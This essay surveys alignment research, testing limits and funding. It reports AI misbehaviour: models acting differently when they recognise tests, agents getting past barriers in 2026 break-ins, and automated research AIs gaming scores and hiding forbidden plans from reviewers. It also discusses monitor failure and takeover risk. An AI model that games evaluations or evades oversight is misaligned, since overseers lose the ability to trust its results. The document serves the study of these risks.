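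Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. The company programmed their engines to turn on full emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky suspects regulators discovered this by testing cars on the road and working out what the software did. Nobody can run the equivalent road test for AI, because it would mean giving a system a real chance to take over. Models already recognise many tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when its misbehaviour fell to zero.

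Wentworth thinks that training on human feedback can hide problems even in a weak model with no tendency to scheme. Similarly, if an executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, the programmers will fix some faults, but they will also write software that fails without sending a message.

Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives 100 faulty answers in every 1,000 and reviewers notice 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the chatbot is much better, but it still gives 20 faulty answers in every 1,000, and reviewers notice none of them. If training also rewards answers that merely look right, the number of hidden faults could grow well beyond 20 while the reviewers' count stays at zero.

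Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The trend is encouraging, but it reflects only the faults that researchers can measure, which makes progress harder to judge.

Testers can also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works perfectly and people everywhere copy it. Nobody thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and nothing in the test results suggested that they should.

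### Would understanding be enough?

If tests cannot certify a superintelligence, developers could wait for a theory before building one, but they could also limit what the system can do or decide not to build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control depends on how well developers can see inside a model, but also on how carefully they train it and whether they are willing to hold it back.

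Soares wants people to "stop entirely" and find another route, such as running copies of human minds on computers. He thinks even a very good theory of AI could fail on the first critical try, as Newton's physics would for a fast enough spacecraft. He also expects researchers who work out how a model thinks to see how to make it more capable before they see how to make it safe. Critics reply that people might learn enough to predict a network's general behaviour without learning how to rebuild it more efficiently.

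Soares also worries that regulators will not be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. One company will report that its model rarely says anything offensive, and another that its tests show the model can't yet deceive people. A regulator without a good theory has little basis for rejecting either claim. Drug regulators can approve a drug without a theory because they can count how many patients recovered or died.

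Understanding also comes in degrees. Regulators investigating Volkswagen only had to find the software that detected when a car was being tested, not explain everything about a diesel engine. A tool that reliably detected deception would be very valuable even if most of the network was still not understood. Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists "digital neuroscience", the ability to read or even rewrite what happens inside a model, among its main reasons for hope. But, as drug researchers know, finding one dangerous mechanism is much easier than showing that there are no others.

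### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, uses "intellectual debt" to mean the gap left when people use an answer before they can explain it. His first examples are drugs. According to its leaflet, nobody knows how modafinil keeps people awake, and people took aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked. Zittrain thinks such debts are often worth taking on, since it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown.

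The debt grows when unexplained products interact. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. Nobody can test them all, so doctors learn about many bad combinations only after patients have taken them. A pharmacologist who knows the drugs' mechanisms can pick out the ones that are likely to interfere with each other.

Software can interact in the same way. In 2011 a biologist noticed that an ordinary used book about flies was on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller's program always set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its price at 1.27059 times the first, probably because that seller did not own a copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in. Each full round of changes therefore multiplied the price by

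0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds. Both rules were simple and sensible, and a test of either program alone would have found nothing wrong. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the result with simple arithmetic. We can't do the same calculation for thousands of AI systems that respond to one another if nobody can state the rules they follow.

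Zittrain wants people to keep a record of where they rely on unexplained answers, and to give researchers access to important models and data so they can look for explanations where the stakes are highest. He doesn't conclude that people should explain every system before using it. His approach is sensible for systems whose failures people can survive, but it doesn't help with a failure that leaves no chance to find the explanation later.

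### Where AI differs from drugs

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI at its current stage is best compared to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", and called for mandatory testing. The comparison with drugs makes AI look safer than it is in some ways and harder to study than it is in others.

A drug molecule does the same thing whether or not anyone is measuring it, though patients may behave differently in a trial. Its harm is also usually limited to the people who take it and sometimes their children, and the harm stops spreading when doctors stop prescribing the drug. An AI system can affect people who never chose to use it, and a capable one might resist being withdrawn. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so a single cue could trigger the same failure in many places at once.

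Karnofsky contrasts AI with drugs, claiming that each stage of drug testing is "reasonably predictive" of the next. His claim is too generous, since only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The more important difference is that no test for AI takeover is equivalent to a drug's final trial in patients.

In other respects AI is far easier to study. Researchers can copy a model, restore it to an earlier moment, change one sentence and run it again, as Anthropic did after the 2026 break-ins, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to their condition before the first dose. Unlike neuroscientists, AI researchers can also record every number inside a network while it runs and change any of them, but they still have to work out what the numbers mean.

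Tests of AI models can also be much larger because they are easy to repeat. If a model gets through a million varied simulations without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on its failure rate in similar simulations at about three per million. But a million runs of one model are more like a million doses given to one patient than a trial of a million patients, so they reveal little about the model's successor. Even if a company's last 20 models had all been safe and the next were of the same general kind, the upper 95% limit on the chance that the next is unsafe would still be 14%.

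### Three AI systems and five conditions

People can rely on testing for a drug with no known mechanism if the test resembles real use, the harm is common enough to detect, the harm appears while someone is looking for it, and researchers can limit the damage. AI testing has a fifth condition, which is that the system must not behave differently because it recognises a test. The table applies all five conditions to three systems.

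| Condition | Flattering chatbot | Autonomous software agent | First superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test resembles real use | Yes, with samples of real conversations | Partly, since simulations leave things out | No, since no real test of a takeover is possible |
| The harm is common enough to detect | Yes for flattery | Not always | No, since one case may be too many |
| The harm appears in time | Flattery does, but its effects may not | Usually, though hidden flaws can last | Perhaps only once it is too late |
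| Testers can limit the damage | Mostly | Yes, if the barriers hold | Nobody knows |
| Recognising a test makes no difference | Developers can check against real use | No | Nobody could safely check |

The flattering chatbot is the easiest case. If it flatters people in 2% of conversations, reviewers should find about ten examples in a sample of 500. Developers can change the training, compare the new version with the old one and go back if it is worse. They can do this without explaining how the network produces flattery.

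The slower effects are harder to test. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano's example of someone learning by trial and error how to persuade a voter, Bob, to choose a candidate. It is much harder to learn that way how to help Bob work out whether he should, because there is no quick measure of success. A chatbot that people rate highly might still gradually make them worse at judging their own ideas. Leaded petrol, another of Wentworth's examples, made engines run more smoothly, but the damage it did to people's minds became clear only after decades of wide use. Developers could give similar groups of users different versions of a chatbot and track the users for a year or more. They would still need a theory of what good advice does for people, but not necessarily a theory of how the network works.

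Autonomous software agents, which write and run code with little supervision, are a harder case. If one action in a million is seriously harmful, a test of 100,000 actions will probably miss the problem, but agents that together take ten million actions a day would cause about ten such incidents daily. Developers can reduce the damage with restricted permissions, backups and human approval for risky steps, but these barriers can also fail, as they did in the 2026 break-ins. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that such behaviour should serve as a "warning shot".

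Developers can use an agent for work that other people can check and reverse before they can fully explain its network, but they need to know enough to design realistic tests, including whether the agent behaves differently when it appears to be in a simulation. The more power they give the agent over things nobody can restore, such as a hospital's only copy of its records, the less they can rely on repairing mistakes afterwards.

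The argument that understanding must come first is strongest for the first superintelligence, which fails or may fail every condition in the table. Tests would still be worth running, because a system that failed one would clearly not be ready. Passing them all would be weak evidence of safety, since a dangerous system with a reason to wait could also pass.

Millidge hopes developers could contain such a system long enough to experiment on it, which would make it more like the software agent. That depends partly on whether people could recognise a dangerous action when they saw one. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another insists that the enemy is performing a ritual to see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and the obvious experiment might kill him.

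In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms considers starting with a weaker system that mostly accepts correction and carefully improving it until it accepts correction in every situation. He takes the idea seriously but thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

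## How should alignment research be divided between theory and experiment?

Most alignment researchers run experiments. By one count, theorists made up about 2% of technical AI safety staff in 2025, although funders have since put much more money into theory. Whether that share is too small depends largely on how likely dangerous failures are to appear while people can still fix them. It also depends on whether theory can improve experimenters' tests, which may be more useful than any guarantee theory could offer by itself.

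### Staff and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time technical staff at each of 67 active organisations. Adding up its entries by category gives 604.

| Main line of work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Theory, agent foundations and provably safe AI | 13 |
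| Everything else | 97 |

The numbers are rough because the author guessed them from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and put each organisation in a single category. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are therefore under interpretability. So are the ten at Timaeus and Simplex, although both organisations work from mathematical theories of learning. Moving those ten to theory would raise its total to 23, or about 4%.

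The count also leaves out most of the people who train commercial models to behave well. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies do this "in some sense". Including them would roughly halve theory's share. Very few people work on ARC's kind of theory. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the number between one and ten, and ARC lists five full-time researchers.

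Funding has changed faster than staffing. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of this work, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It has since awarded more than £27 million.

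UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In one project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training procedure that should reach different solutions with known probabilities. They hope to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones, the danger that singular learning theory describes. The institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

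Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted a larger sum, $160 million, to Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The whole grant is about 13 times what Coefficient Giving gave to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus launched Resolution in June 2026 under the name Sequent, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, leads its research. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several kinds of theory and on related experiments. Some of its staff already worked on theory elsewhere, though, so the field will grow by less than Resolution does.

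### Does almost nobody work on alignment?

The day after the launch, two AI safety researchers posted *PSA*, claiming in its title that almost nobody was directly working on aligning superintelligence. They could name only ARC, probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. They wrote that most other safety researchers help indirectly, for example by measuring what models can do or making current models behave. They later softened the title, which they called "unnecessarily provocative". They also said that they were not claiming this division was a mistake, and that neither of them worked on alignment.

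One commenter replied that probably a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who study how to supervise models on difficult tasks, how training generalizes, and what happens inside networks. Many of them hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and then continue "building the plane as we fly it". Another commenter asked why ARC's speculative attempt to explain networks should count as alignment when interpretability research on current models did not.

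The two sides largely agree about what people are doing but disagree about which of that work will still matter for a superintelligence. A third commenter clarified the disagreement by distinguishing the goal of finding a method that works for AI of any ability from the goal of finding one that works on the earliest superintelligent systems, which might then have time to align their successors. Very few people pursue the first goal, and a few hundred is a reasonable estimate for the second. The original post is therefore misleading about the field as a whole, but it identifies a real shortage of work on methods that would keep working as AI improves.

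### Shared bets and false progress

Resolution's founders believe that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets, most of which are purely empirical". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains how these bets could fail together. Some researchers try to shape how training generalizes, but very capable models might learn to do whatever gets rewarded, however developers set up the training. Others build systems to monitor and contain AI, but these will eventually stop working because people will be unable to recognise a harmful action even when somebody points it out. Still others try to detect misalignment, but detection is of limited use without a remedy.

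Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, people would probably have months or years to find new ones while also dealing with a series of emergencies, so he wants some researchers to work on new methods now. Drug companies have lost heavily by pursuing the same ideas as one another, as the Vertex analysts' count of abandoned projects showed.

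OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, and in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* it says independent theoretical work would be especially important if today's main methods don't scale as expected. Clark, in *Import AI 461*, thinks the industry copes tolerably well with today's failures by watching for them and fixing them, but he expects people to need better methods once AI systems build large parts of their successors.

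Theory could also help researchers reject methods that only seem to work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed methods are good, and that an experiment passes 90% of good methods and 10% of bad ones. It passes 9 good methods and 99 bad ones, so only 8% of those that pass are good. If theory provided a second check with the same accuracy and independent errors, about 8 good methods and 10 bad ones would pass both, and the share of good methods would rise to about 45%.

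A second experiment often misses the same problems as the first, while a mathematical argument is more likely to be wrong for different reasons. But Resolution's founders overstate the value of the proofs they expect to produce when they write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", because those proofs will deal with simplified versions of real training. They acknowledge this simplification, and say that an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

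### Feedback and short deadlines

Some of Christiano's views also support the case for experiment. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work even for broadly superhuman AI, but that developers will apply them too poorly to prevent a disaster. He calls the room for improvement in existing methods one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. If he is right, more careful training and testing would help more than a new theory. He wants the large majority of alignment work to go into scientific understanding, much of which comes from experiments on current models, and only "a bit of effort" into fundamentally new methods.

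Experimenters also find out sooner when they are wrong. OpenAI argues that gradually releasing more capable systems reveals problems early and shows which safeguards work in practice. A theorist can spend years on an idea before anyone knows whether it applies to a real model, as happened with agent foundations. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, in which case a theory that takes ten years to develop would come too late.

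Both sides appeal to the history of technology. One commenter on *PSA* suggested asking whether engineers could still have built a particular machine if either theory or experiment had been extremely expensive. The commenter thinks stealth aircraft would have been impossible without theory. Calculating the right shape made them 1,000 to 10,000 times less visible to radar, while special materials added only about another factor of ten. Another commenter called stealth aircraft one technology among thousands and, like Millidge, argued that theory usually comes after trial and error.

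The nuclear reactor is a better guide to how theory and experiment fit together. Before the first reactor ran in Chicago in 1942, physicists knew that a chain reaction would grow exponentially if each split atom led, on average, to more than one further split. They could not calculate this average from first principles because it depended on tiny impurities in the materials, so they measured it in piles of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction. They knew from theory what to measure and which value was dangerous. Alignment researchers can also experiment on weak models, but they don't yet know of any measurement with a comparable danger threshold.

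### A small model of the choice

A simple calculation shows which disagreements matter most. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Let *x* be the share of the research budget spent on experiment, and let *p* be the chance that dangerous failures show up in time to fix. If they do, suppose that researchers succeed with probability *a*√*x*. If they don't, only theory helps, and the probability is *b*√(1 − *x*). The overall chance of success is

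*p* × *a*√*x* + (1 − *p*) × *b*√(1 − *x*)

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since spending four times as much on either kind of work only doubles its chance of success. At the best split, moving a little money in either direction makes no difference, so the two terms must change at the same rate:

*pa* ÷ (2√*x*) = (1 − *p*)*b* ÷ (2√(1 − *x*))

Rearranging and squaring gives

*x*/(1 − *x*) = (*pa* / ((1 − *p*)*b*))²

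The table uses this formula with *a* set to 0.6. The last column uses theory's current share of staff, about 2%, as a stand-in for its share of spending.

| *p* | *b* | Best share for theory | Success at the best split | Success with 2% on theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 3% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 31.6% | 31.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 58% | 27.7% | 20.8% |

Christiano's estimate that existing methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down corresponds loosely to the first row, where the present division is about right. Somebody who expects most dangerous failures to stay hidden is closer to the last row and should want more than half of the money to go to theory. How the money should be divided therefore depends partly on whether people will get a second chance.

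Spending too little on theory makes almost no difference in the first two rows but loses about seven percentage points in the third. Someone who thinks the second and third rows are equally likely should therefore not wait to find out which is right. If they average *pa* and (1 − *p*)*b* over the two rows and put the averages into the formula, theory gets 29%.

Because the model uses square roots, the first small sum spent on either kind of work is always worthwhile, so the best split always funds both. But if a theory is useful only when it is nearly complete, a small budget for it may achieve nothing. The model also treats researchers as interchangeable, though a mathematician can't simply replace an engineer who trains large models, and it leaves out how long each kind of work takes.

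Its most serious omission is that theory can improve experiments. In the second row, raising theory's share from 2% to 10% adds only half a percentage point to the chance of success. But suppose the extra theory also leads to tests that catch more failures in time, so that *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of success is then

0.6 × 0.6 × √0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 × √0.1 ≈ 36.7%

The improvement in testing adds another five points, ten times as much as the theory contributes directly.

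### Better tests or more candidates

Faster screening failed to make new drugs cheaper. The formula used to show the value of a better drug test can also be applied to alignment methods. Chen and colleagues report that, for each fault, their automated researchers' best result came from roughly 150 scored methods. If the score had a correlation of 0.4 with good behaviour in real use, raising the correlation to 0.5 would help about as much as testing 1,300 methods instead of 150 with the old score.

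Some of this improvement could come from theory. A method for estimating how often rare failures occur would let developers compare two models that both pass every ordinary test, and a theory of generalization might help them choose which unfamiliar situations to test. Both could be useful even if neither could certify that a superintelligence is safe.

Experimenters can also improve tests. Chen's team found that when they trained a model to do well on a single benchmark, or standard test, the gains did not carry over to others. For their main results, they used three to five benchmarks for each fault. They also suggest training a model to predict the faults of the next generation of AI from the training and faults of earlier generations. Researchers could check these predictions against past models before relying on them.

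A funder who wants better tests can therefore find good work to support in both theory and experiment. AI companies, like drug companies, may neglect building and checking tests because a better test also helps their competitors. If so, this work would be a particularly good use of public and charitable money.

### When AI does the research

AI is making some experiments very cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each automated researcher, not counting the chips for training, and $150 an hour for each human. The automated researchers surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, although the humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

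The team also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to align a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one used only about 2,400 training examples. The model trained with that solution scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered the same ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the score is weak evidence about faults nobody has thought to measure.

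Resolution's founders conclude that cheap experiments are a reason to spend a larger share on theory. They point out that AI has become much better at mathematics, citing its 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. They also expect researchers sorting through a large volume of AI-written results to need a second way to reject bad ones. They admit that, besides proving clearly stated theorems, someone has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and they think AI still has worse judgement about this than the best human researchers.

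Irving also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new model is safe, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. People can reliably check whether a program runs or a proof is valid. But alignment research also depends on many judgements about what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one, and people are much worse at making these.

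An AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. It may also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. For example, an AI doing alignment research might store a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and so reveal the test to the model.

Mistakes can also enter when people combine results that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that the chance of scheming starts at 50% and that each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the papers reveal nothing if it is. The chance of scheming is then

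0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times the first answer, even though the shared assumption is the only error in the papers. Using AI models as researchers makes such links more likely, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to reason in similar ways. They can also produce far more papers than anyone can read closely.

In most sciences, later results expose mistakes like these, but in alignment the later result could be the release of a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train research AIs on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, as in debate. The first remedy requires a way to predict whether the skill will carry over, and existing versions of the second cannot properly combine uncertain answers that depend on one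 another. Theorists could help with both problems. The team also proposes a useful experiment in which research AIs attempt real projects that people finished after the AIs' training data ends, so that the correct results are already known.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, sorts alignment research by how people can check its results. He uses "conceptual research" for questions that neither experiments nor formal methods do much to settle. Einstein's theory of relativity does not count, despite being a great conceptual advance, because it made testable predictions. Carlsmith expects that AI will be able to do the more checkable kinds of alignment research by about the time it can do other sciences, since companies will have strong reasons to solve the same problems there. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of judging philosophy and predictions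 about the distant future.

For planning automated research, the distinction between work that researchers can check and work they can't is more useful than the one between theory and experiment. ARC's work is theoretical, but researchers can check many of its estimates by running the network being studied. An experiment on a small model can be easy to run and still depend on a judgement about superintelligence that researchers can't check.

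Clear measurements do not remove the need for supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the automated researchers reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in some they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that the team reported, but the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

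### Time for slower research

Chen's team warns that automation may speed up progress on AI's abilities more than progress on alignment. The team could test a method in half an hour because the faults it studied appear quickly, but some more serious faults may appear only when an AI system works for days.

A delay between models would help the slower research catch up. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That is long enough for a careful set of experiments but short for theoretical work. ARC might find out within 6 to 12 months that its approach is failing, but that period is two to six times as long as the proposed wait.

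Christiano doubts that people could hold back uncontrollable AI for as long as four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Any delay would therefore be most useful to theorists who had already started.
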